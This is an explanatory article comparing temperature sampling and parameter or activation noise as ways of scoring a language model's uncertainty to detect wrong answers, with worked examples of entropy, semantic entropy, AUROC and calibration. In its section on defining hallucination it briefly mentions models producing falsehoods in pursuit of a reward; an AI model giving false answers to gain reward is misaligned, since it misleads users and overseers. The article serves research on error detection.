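# Parameter perturbation and temperature sampling as measures of a language model's uncertainty about wrong answers

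## What does it mean to say that a language model is uncertain of its answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. It will answer a question whether or not its training supplied the facts, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers therefore want to give each answer a number that tends to be high when the answer is wrong. In temperature sampling, they run the same model on the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how much the answers differ. In parameter perturbation, they slightly change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and check whether the answer stays the same. Advocates of perturbation argue that it reveals gaps in what a model learned that repeated sampling misses. Whether they are right depends in part on what "uncertain" means for a language model, and people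 use the word in several ways.

### From logits to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The capital of Australia is", and their logits are 3 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

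A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position, until an end marker comes up. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random from the distribution, usually after dividing the logits by a temperature, which makes the distribution flatter or sharper. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x*, for a model with parameters θ, is the product of the steps:

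$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

Each factor depends on the tokens already chosen. If the first token of the answer is "Syd", then "ney" is almost certain to follow, even if the model is uncertain of its answer about Australia.

Entropy puts a single number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For the three cities, it is 0.52 with natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 1.10. The same formula works for whole answers instead of tokens, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives this "predictive entropy" as the starting point for estimates based on sampling. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers sample a few and use their frequencies in place of the probabilities.

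### Ambiguity and ignorance

Someone about to call a fair coin is unsure of the result, and watching another thousand tosses would not help. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The same person may also be unsure who the mayor of a distant town is, but they could find out from a local newspaper. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more information can reduce it.

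Both kinds of uncertainty have counterparts in language models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a request for a story as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since many different stories would be equally good replies. Its examples of epistemic uncertainty are questions about niche technical matters or about events after training. The distinction matters when looking for wrong answers, because ten different dates for one battle are a sign of error, while ten different stories are not.

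The Bayesian account makes the distinction exact. A finite set of training data *D* does not single out one setting of the parameters; many settings would fit it about equally well. The posterior over parameters, written *p*(θ | *D*), is the probability distribution over the settings that remain plausible once the data are in. An ideal prediction would average over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

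Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) point out in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that ordinary training, with the usual penalty on large parameter values, amounts to looking for the peak of the posterior and discarding the rest. A Bayesian would need the discarded part to measure epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the full posterior for a model with billions of parameters, so methods that perturb parameters use a substitute for it.

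With a posterior in hand, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two terms:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The first term is the entropy of the answer averaged over the parameter settings, and it represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which measures how much the settings disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty.

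A yes-or-no question with two equally plausible parameter settings illustrates the split. If both settings give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one setting gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives "no" a probability of 1, the average and the entropy are the same as before, but each setting on its own has an entropy of zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

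This second situation is the best argument for perturbing parameters. Training produces only one of the two settings, and that one puts all its probability on a single answer, so every sample gives the same answer. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, make the general point that a sharp next-token distribution can look the same whether the evidence supports one answer or fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) happened to settle on one of several answers that the data leave open.

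The claim that sampling measures aleatoric uncertainty and perturbation measures epistemic uncertainty is at best roughly true, though papers in the area often take it for granted. When the training text mentioned a fact rarely or inconsistently, ignorance of that fact can also show up as a flat distribution inside a single model, which ordinary sampling will register. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats variation across sampling runs as a mixture of both kinds. Ou and colleagues consider the two-way division too crude for language models and prefer to ask whether the variation enters through the input, the parameters, the token distributions or the decoding rule, which an experimenter can control.

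### Three measurements that go by one name

A language model's own uncertainty may mean how much its outputs vary under repeated sampling, how sensitive its answer is to changes in its parameters, or the confidence level it gives when asked. That confidence level can be a percentage the model states, or it can come from a method called P(True), which prompts the model to judge a proposed answer and measures the probability it assigns to the answer being true.

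These measurements only partly agree. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, compared output spread with sensitivity using Llama-2-7B-chat on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For each question, they drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.5 with the model unchanged. They then generated ten more by greedy decoding while adding random noise to the model's internal activations, as a substitute for changing its parameters. Across questions, the entropies of the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.58, so each accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Ten samples give a noisy estimate of entropy, so sampling error probably explains some of the disagreement, but the correlation still suggests that the two methods don't measure the same thing.

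Sensitivity and self-report are less closely related. Grünefeld and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty in four language models from the gradient of the answer's probability, which measures how fast that probability changes as the parameters change. The rank correlation between this estimate and the model's self-reported confidence, P(True), was about −0.2 on both of their question sets. One would expect a negative correlation, since the gradient estimate measures doubt and P(True) measures confidence, but full agreement would give −1.

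A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The paper also cites evidence that the models' internal representations are still informative in these cases, so the problem is at least partly in how the models report their confidence.

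Self-report does better in some other studies. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews work by Tian and colleagues in which stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 80% were closer to being right 80% of the time. It also reviews a study by Xiong and colleagues in which agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. The paper itself finds that which method appears better can depend on how the measurement is done, even when the answers are identical, so any comparison of uncertainty scores calls for caution, including one that leaves out self-report.

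### What the experiments count as a hallucination

To test an uncertainty score, an experimenter has to judge each answer. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues use the simplest criterion and "treat incorrect answers as hallucinations". They generate several answers to a question, take the most frequent one, and check it against an answer key. Other experiments check the greedy answer instead, but in both cases a hallucination is a fluent answer that is incorrect according to the key. Llama-2-7B-chat got about 24% of the GSM8K questions right, so by this definition about three quarters of its answers are hallucinations, including any that were wrong because of an arithmetic mistake.

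Many writers use the word "uncertain" more narrowly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers G12D. A model that absorbed a popular misconception from its training text gives the same wrong answer each time. Farquhar and colleagues treat that as a separate fault, along with systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and they think it unhelpful to group these faults with confabulations.

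Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that never varies. Perturbing the parameters might reveal it if the underlying misconception disappears when the parameters change, but not if the misconception persists under every plausible setting of the parameters. An experiment that counts all errors alike mixes these cases in unknown proportions.

Marking by answer key has other limits. The benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) counts a wrong answer given with an expression of doubt as an error but not a hallucination, because the model did not present it as fact. It also checks for false details attached to a correct main answer, which marking by key would miss. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes hallucination, defined as inconsistency with the input or the training data, from being wrong about the world.

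Sometimes the right verdict on an answer depends on who is judging it. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might call it true.

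The working definition is still useful, because it takes little effort to apply, anyone can check it, and it applies in the same way to every score under test. But results about "hallucination detection" that rely on this definition show only how well a score predicts errors on questions that have an answer key.

### Scoring the scores

Once every answer has an uncertainty score and has been judged right or wrong, the standard measure of how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has an AUROC of 0.5. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100 and write 71.56 for 0.7156.

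Suppose three wrong answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two right answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. They form six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A pair is in the correct order if the wrong answer has the higher score. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than both right answers, which gives four pairs in the correct order. The wrong answer at 0.2 scores higher than the right answer at 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.5, which gives one more. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

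The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five by a hundred leaves it at 0.83, although a score of 0.009 can no longer be read as a 90% chance of error. Grünefeld and colleagues rely on this property because their estimate contains an unknown scale factor that differs for each model. They can ignore the factor when ranking answers from a single model, since it doesn't change the order. However, their numbers are not probabilities and cannot be compared across models.

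AUROC therefore measures ranking, not calibration, and a method can be good at one and poor at the other. Manchingal and colleagues tested the model Gemma-2-9B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with a supporting passage supplied. One method drew parameter settings from an approximate posterior, and another averaged five separately fine-tuned versions of the model. They detected wrong answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.845 and 0.847. But their expected calibration errors, which average the gap between confidence and accuracy, were 0.435 for the first method and 0.045 for the second. Either method could be used to send the most doubtful tenth of answers to a human checker, but only the averaged versions could be used to tell a user "this is 90% likely to be right".

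If a method changes the model's answers as well as their scores, it also changes which answers are wrong, so its AUROC is calculated on a slightly different set of errors from that of the method it is compared with. When Liu, Pourreza and colleagues added noise to temperature sampling on GSM8K, accuracy moved only from 23.64% to 24.09%, so the effect there is probably small. It could be larger with heavier perturbations.

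The question is whether temperature sampling or parameter perturbation gives a score that more often ranks a wrong answer above a right one, and why. The direct tests so far use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. These models have about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the results do not settle the question for the largest current models.

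## What does disagreement among temperature samples measure?

Any uncertainty score that comes from repeated sampling depends partly on a number the experimenter picks, the temperature *T*. With the logits divided by *T*, the probability of token *i*, with logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature *T* raises each of the model's probabilities at *T* = 1 to the power 1/*T* and divides by the new total. If a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at *T* = 1, the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2, the squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and the new probabilities are about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The entropy falls to about 0.35. At *T* = 2 the probabilities become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the entropy rises to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10. The model's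 parameters, and therefore what it has learned, are the same at all three temperatures.

The amount of disagreement means little without knowing the temperature. However, AUROC depends on how questions rank by disagreement, not on the amount. Whether temperature changes that ranking depends on how the score is computed from the samples.

### From samples to a score

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model asked whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare. Suppose we sample five answers and get "Shylock" twice, "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" twice, and "Jessica" once.

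Answer entropy treats each distinct answer as a separate outcome and uses its frequency as its probability. Here the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.05. The measure works well when answers have a standard form, such as the final number in a mathematical word problem. On the Shakespeare question it exaggerates the disagreement, because four of the five answers name the same man.

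Predictive entropy uses the model's own probabilities for the sampled texts. The average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the samples estimates the entropy of the distribution over all possible texts. Long answers are a problem, because each extra token multiplies in another factor below one. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a probability of 0.41, while one of eight such tokens has 0.17. Researchers therefore often divide each log probability by the number of tokens |*y<sub>k</sub>*|:

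$$\hat{H}_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_k|}\log p(y_k \mid x)$$

Both answers now contribute 0.22. But this is an average surprise per token, which is no longer the entropy of any distribution over answers, and predictable words lower it. In "Shylock in Merchant of Venice", the uncertainty is about the name, and the words after it add length but very little surprise. Even without length normalisation, the average estimates the cross-entropy between two distributions, rather than the entropy of either, if an experimenter samples at *T* = 0.5 but takes the log probabilities from the model at *T* = 1.

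Lexical similarity uses no probabilities. It is the average word overlap over all pairs of samples, and low similarity counts as high uncertainty. One simple measure of overlap divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the pair. By this measure, the short and long answers naming Shylock have an overlap of 0.2, and "Jessica" has no overlap with any other answer. The average over the ten pairs is 0.28, which is low given that four of the five samples agree.

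Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. An entailment model checks whether one answer follows from another, and two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. The discrete version then takes the entropy of the group frequencies. In the example these are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50, less than half the answer entropy. Another version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, often after length normalisation, and uses the totals as weights.

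Lamb and colleagues found that the standard entailment models used to group answers often fail to match "20" with "twenty", which inflates the entropy, and sometimes match two dates a day apart, which lowers it. To avoid these errors, they converted numbers and dates to a standard form before grouping.

*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores on four question sets, drawing five samples per question. The probabilities of the generated texts were available for three of its models (Falcon-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Falcon-40B). Averaging its results over these twelve combinations of model and question set, with the best temperature for each, gives an AUROC of 0.70 for entropy over ungrouped texts and 0.76 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy scored higher in all twelve. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.75, so most of the improvement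 came from grouping texts by meaning and little from the entropy formula.

### When temperature can change the ranking

With only two possible answers and exact probabilities, temperature makes no difference to the ranking. Let the answers have probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* at *T* = 1. Dividing the logits by *T* divides the log odds by *T*:

$$\log\frac{p(T)}{1-p(T)} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

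The entropy of a two-way choice depends only on how far the log odds are from zero, and it falls as that distance grows. Sampling at temperature *T* divides every question's log odds by *T*, so it doesn't change which of two questions has the higher entropy. For example, at *T* = 1, a question whose favoured answer has probability 0.7 has an entropy of 0.61, and one whose favoured answer has probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33. At *T* = 0.5 the entropies are 0.43 and 0.07. Because the questions stay in the same order, the AUROC is identical at every temperature above zero.

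If AUROC changes with temperature while the graded answers stay fixed, one of the conditions that this argument leaves out must explain the change.

One is the finite number of samples. Suppose we draw ten samples for each of the same two questions. At *T* = 0.2 the favoured answers have probabilities of 0.986 and 0.99998, so about 87% of the time both sets of ten are unanimous and the questions tie at zero. At *T* = 5 the probabilities are 0.54 and 0.61, and ten samples are too few to tell them apart reliably. The samples are most informative about the order of the two questions at some temperature in between, which depends on how sharp the model's distributions were to begin with. Discrete semantic entropy is especially prone to ties, because five samples allow only seven different values.

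The number of possible answers also matters. Suppose one question has two answers with probability 0.5 each, and another has one answer at 0.7 and three at 0.1 each. At *T* = 1 their entropies are 0.69 and 0.94, so the second question appears more uncertain even though it has a clear leading answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 leaves the first entropy at 0.69 but reduces the second to 0.28, because the three unlikely answers become less probable. The order reverses even without sampling error. Entropy at a lower temperature depends more on competition between the leading answers and less on the number of unlikely alternatives.

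The remaining condition is that an answer consists of a single token. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, write the temperature formula for one generation step. The model applies it separately at each step, which is different from applying it once to the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one, so the three complete answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Applying *T* = 0.5 to whole answers would raise the probability of the answer beginning with B to 0.47. Applying it token by token lowers that probability to 0.31, because A becomes more likely at the first step. The spread of sampled answers therefore depends partly on where in the sentence the alternatives diverge.

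### Detection at different temperatures

Experiments confirm that the effect can be large, though not always in the same direction. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects GPT-3.5-Turbo's wrong answers at four temperatures. Lamb and colleagues drew ten samples per question from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared two fixed temperatures from earlier work on semantic entropy. The table gives the AUROCs, with group frequencies as the weights for Qwen.

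| Model | Question set | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1.0 | *T* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | TriviaQA | 0.579 | – | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.732 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | SciQ | 0.548 | – | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.773 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | – | 0.833 | – | 0.755 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Natural Questions | – | 0.749 | – | 0.690 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | SQuAD | – | 0.653 | – | 0.590 | – |

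For GPT-3.5-Turbo, results improved as the temperature rose to 1.4. The standard deviations are about 0.04 to 0.06, so neighbouring temperatures are hard to distinguish, but the difference between the lowest and highest temperatures is too large to be due to chance. The score for lexical similarity also rose with temperature, from 0.649 to 0.792 on TriviaQA. For Qwen, a temperature of 0.5 gave better results than 1.0 on all three question sets. A plausible explanation for the contrast is that GPT-3.5-Turbo had sharper distributions to start with and produced mostly unanimous samples at 0.3, but the two studies also used different prompts and grading, which could have contributed.

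Another result from Song and colleagues fits that explanation. They counted the questions for which each score rose at every temperature step from 0.3 to 1.4. The exact entropy of a one-token answer would rise at every step for any question with more than one possible answer, unless the answers are equally likely. Semantic entropy, estimated from samples of longer answers, rose at every step for only about 4% of TriviaQA questions. Song and colleagues note that its values often cluster around a few points.

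The temperature used for a sampling score can also determine how much better a rival method looks. Song and colleagues' method perturbs the input, not the parameters. It rephrases the question in nine ways, collects several answers to each version, and measures how similarities among the questions correspond to similarities among the answers. On TriviaQA at *T* = 0.3, it had an AUROC of 0.870, ahead of semantic entropy by 0.29. At 1.4 the lead was 0.08, and on SciQ it shrank from 0.22 to 0.02. A reader who saw only the results at the lowest temperature would conclude that repeated sampling hardly works. The same problem arises when the rival is parameter noise, so a fair test has to vary the noise and the temperature together.

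Cecere and colleagues studied the choice of temperature more widely, using four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and up to 1,000 questions from each of four sets. They graded a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1, so changing the temperature of the five samples did not change which answers counted as wrong. The best temperature for semantic entropy with Falcon-40B was 0.6 on TriviaQA but 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. With Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA.

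Picking one of five temperatures at random lowered AUROC by an average of 5.85% relative to the best temperature, or roughly 0.04 on a typical score of 0.75. Using the temperature that had worked best on other models and question sets was hardly better, lowering it by 5.34%. Some drops were much larger. With Falcon-40B on SVAMP, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.768 at the best temperature and only 0.654 at the one chosen from other models and question sets.

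Their remedy, Monte Carlo Temperature, draws each of the five samples at a different temperature (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0). The average loss fell to 3.77%. They describe this as statistically on a par with the best fixed temperature, meaning only that they found no significant difference. The true loss is probably smaller than 3.77%, because they chose the best temperature using the test questions, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Mixing temperatures seems a sensible default when there are no labelled questions to tune on.

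One can fit the temperature using labelled questions. Lamb and colleagues used about 60,000 questions per set to choose the single value of *T* that most improved the model's token probabilities on known answers. They did not tune it for AUROC, but AUROC mostly improved too. With group frequencies as weights and the greedy answer graded, Qwen's AUROC reached 0.849 on TriviaQA, 0.758 on Natural Questions and 0.707 on SQuAD, all higher than at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. The improvement over 0.5 was small except on SQuAD, where the model receives a passage that contains the answer. With probability weights on Natural Questions, the fitted temperature did slightly worse than 0.5 (0.737 compared with 0.745).

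These are all short answers. In long chains of reasoning, temperature also changes the text on which the model bases its later predictions. Wu and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over each solution. Although they always calculated this entropy at *T* = 1, it rose with the sampling temperature, because an unlikely token can lead into a passage where the next step is less predictable.

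On easy and medium problems, correct solutions had lower entropy than incorrect ones at high temperatures but higher entropy at low temperatures. On one hard problem, where only 2 of 1,024 solutions were correct, the correct ones did not reliably have lower entropy. This shows that low entropy is a poor guide to which solution to trust when a problem is hard. It doesn't show that sampling fails to flag hard problems, because Wu and colleagues compared solutions to the same problem, whereas AUROC usually compares answers to different questions.

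### Is the disagreement only aleatoric?

A confidently wrong model tends to repeat its mistake, as Song and colleagues point out. They give this as a reason for the common view that repeated sampling captures only aleatoric uncertainty, but the view does not follow from it.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give a derivation that shows why. Let *X* be a context and *Y* the token that actually comes next. Write *p<sub>X</sub>* for the true distribution of that token and *q<sub>X</sub>* for the model's prediction. The model's average loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, splits into two parts:

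$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_X(Y)\big] = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_X \,\|\, q_X)\big]}_{\text{reducible}}$$

The irreducible part is the entropy that remains even for someone who knows the true distribution, so it is aleatoric. The reducible part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two match.

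Now suppose that the model is fully calibrated. This means that among all the contexts where it makes a particular prediction, the next tokens occur with exactly the predicted frequencies. Within such a group of contexts, the average of −log *q<sub>X</sub>*(*Y*) is simply the entropy of *q<sub>X</sub>*. Averaging over all the groups gives

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(q_X)\big]$$

The average entropy of the model's predictions therefore equals its whole loss, including the reducible part.

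It remains to show that the reducible part represents missing knowledge. Calibration also implies that the entropy of *Y* for someone who sees only the prediction, *H*(*Y* | *q<sub>X</sub>*), equals the same average entropy. Someone who sees the whole context has a remaining entropy of *H*(*Y* | *X*), and being told the prediction as well would not help, since the context already determines it. The difference between the two is the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction:

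$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(q_X)\big] = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q_X)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose half of a set of questions have the answer "yes" and half have "no", and the wording always determines which. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart gives each answer a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, and its samples split evenly, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The questions are unambiguous, so the aleatoric term is zero and all of the disagreement comes from the model's ignorance. Sampling at *T* = 1 detects this ignorance without any change to the parameters.

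The same reasoning applies to whole answers if the model is calibrated over them. For a factual question with one correct answer, much of the aleatoric uncertainty lies in the wording, and semantic entropy removes most of that. The remaining uncertainty should be largely epistemic. This may partly explain why grouping by meaning improved detection in every combination that Cecere and colleagues tested. Questions with several correct answers are an exception, because a model that has learned all of them will also spread its samples among them.

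The identity concerns averages, so it does not determine how much of the entropy on a particular question is epistemic. A single model can give "heads" and "tails" 0.5 each either because it is predicting a fair coin toss or because it cannot recall the result of a past one. The identity also concerns the model's training text, which can be false. If half the sources give the wrong date for a battle, a model that reproduces the split is calibrated to the text, and the disagreement is aleatoric with respect to text prediction.

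If a model is calibrated at *T* = 1, an answer it gives a probability of 0.7 is right 70% of the time. Sampling at *T* = 0.5 produces that answer 91% of the time, so the entropy of the samples understates the loss. A model that is overconfident at *T* = 1 may need a higher temperature for its entropy to match its loss, and Lamb and colleagues' fitting procedure searches for that temperature.

The derivation assumes that the model is calibrated. If it isn't, the reducible loss also includes a calibration error, which is the average divergence between the actual frequencies and the ones the model predicts, and the entropy of the predictions need not reflect that error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the assumption by recalibrating 45 publicly available models, which reduced the loss on new text by less than 0.34%. This is good evidence that models are well calibrated for next-token prediction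 on ordinary text. Lamb and colleagues note that calibration often deteriorates in training after pretraining, so the evidence is weaker for the instruction-tuned models used in most hallucination experiments.

The strongest case for perturbing parameters is a model that is certain of one of two answers that its training data support equally. A model that was regularly certain in such cases would be right only about half the time, so it would not be calibrated. The confident mistakes that Song and colleagues describe are also calibration failures if they happen more often than the model's stated probabilities allow. Parameter perturbation therefore adds the most where a model is overconfident, provided that other plausible parameter settings would give a different answer.

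## How is uncertainty estimated by changing a model's parameters?

Changing a model's parameters says something about its uncertainty only if the changes are plausible, meaning that the altered model would still fit the training data. In the Bayesian account, the posterior measures that plausibility. Bayes' rule combines how well a setting θ predicts the data with a prior *p*(θ), the distribution over settings before any data come in:

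$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

With *S* draws θ<sub>1</sub>, …, θ<sub>S</sub> from the posterior, the Bayesian prediction would be easy to approximate. One would run the model with each setting and average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

Drawing parameter settings from the posterior is difficult. Computing *p*(*D* | θ) for a single setting takes a pass through the whole training set, which can contain trillions of tokens, and the integral in the denominator covers billions of dimensions. Even a Gaussian approximation needs a covariance for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues note that developers often keep their training data private, which makes the calculation even harder for outsiders.

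Practical methods therefore draw parameters from a simpler distribution, *q*(θ), meant to approximate the posterior. How well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty depends on how closely *q*(θ) matches the posterior.

### Injecting noise

Liu and colleagues build *q* directly around the trained weights. They fix most parameters at their trained values and let a subset 𝒮 vary:

$$q(\theta) = \prod_{i \notin \mathcal{S}} \delta(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)\; \prod_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{U}(\theta_i \mid \bar\theta_i,\; \bar\theta_i + \alpha)$$

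Here θ̄<sub>i</sub> is the trained value of a parameter, δ is a distribution that always gives that value, and 𝒰 is a uniform distribution from θ̄<sub>i</sub> to θ̄<sub>i</sub> + α.

The subset consists of bias terms in the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's representation separately. A bias is a constant added to a unit regardless of the input. Changing it has much the same effect as adding a number to the unit's activation, so the program can do that instead of changing the stored weights.

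For one question, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector ε with one entry per dimension of the model's internal representation, each from 𝒰(0, α).
2. Generate a response. At every token, add ε to the MLP activations in each of the chosen layers, then pick the token at temperature *T*.
3. Repeat until there are *K* responses, with a new ε for each.
4. Compute the answer entropy, or another measure of disagreement, from the *K* answers.

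The noise ε stays fixed for a whole response because the Bayesian formula averages over complete answers, each generated with a single parameter setting. With new noise at every token, different parameter settings would generate different parts of the same answer.

The same ε is used in every layer for a more practical reason. Transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so independent noise from different layers partly cancels. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, shared noise gave a higher AUROC than independent noise (0.827 compared with 0.802). But at the same α, shared noise also disturbs the model more. If the noise simply added up over nine layers, its spread would grow ninefold when shared and threefold when independent. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether sharing helped or whether the model just needed more noise.

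By default, Liu and colleagues perturb roughly the top third of the layers, such as layers 20 to 32 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. They sample ten responses at a temperature of 0.5, so the disagreement comes from both the noise and the random choice of tokens. At temperature zero, it comes only from the noise.

Adding noise to activations instead of weights also saves computation, because a model can generate ten responses, each with its own noise, in a single batch rather than ten separate runs. Liu and colleagues report no noticeable delay compared with ordinary sampling.

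### Does activation noise stand in for weight noise?

Suppose a unit *i* in an MLP layer receives inputs *h<sub>j</sub>* through weights *w<sub>ij</sub>*, has a bias *b<sub>i</sub>*, and passes the total through an activation function φ. Liu and colleagues add the same random number ε to every weight leading into the unit:

$$\phi\Big(\sum_j (w_{ij} + \varepsilon)\, h_j + b_i\Big) = \phi\Big(\sum_j w_{ij} h_j + b_i + \varepsilon \sum_j h_j\Big)$$

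The weight noise adds ε times the sum of the inputs. If that sum is about the same for every text, the added term is a random constant, which is what noise in the bias would produce. Weight noise between 0 and β then corresponds to bias noise between 0 and β∑<sub>j</sub>*h<sub>j</sub>*.

The algebra is right, but it covers only weight noise that moves all the weights into a unit together. Suppose a unit has two inputs, and one question activates only the first while another activates only the second. If the two weights vary independently, the unit's response to one question can be uncertain while its response to the other is not. Bias noise shifts the unit by the same random amount for both questions, so it cannot represent a model that has learned one weight well and the other badly. Any difference between the questions must then come from how easily noise that isn't specific to either one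 changes each answer.

The algorithm also differs slightly from the derivation, because it adds the noise to the activation function's output instead of inside the function. Liu and colleagues describe their implementation as approximate.

### What the noise takes for granted

Liu and colleagues justify a narrow *q* by noting that posteriors tend to narrow as training data increase, and language models train on enormous amounts of data. Posteriors do narrow in the directions in parameter space that the data constrain. But a large model also has many directions in which its parameters can move while barely affecting the fit, and more data of the same kind does little to narrow the posterior there.

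Uniform noise between 0 and α has a mean of α/2, so the distribution is not centred on the trained weights, although they describe it that way. With α = 0.07, all the perturbed models share an average shift of 0.035, while the noise that makes them differ has a standard deviation of 0.020. They chose this shift deliberately, because the activation function in most of these models biases activations towards non-negative values. The shift doesn't seem essential, since noise centred on zero did almost as well with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense (0.723 compared with 0.728).

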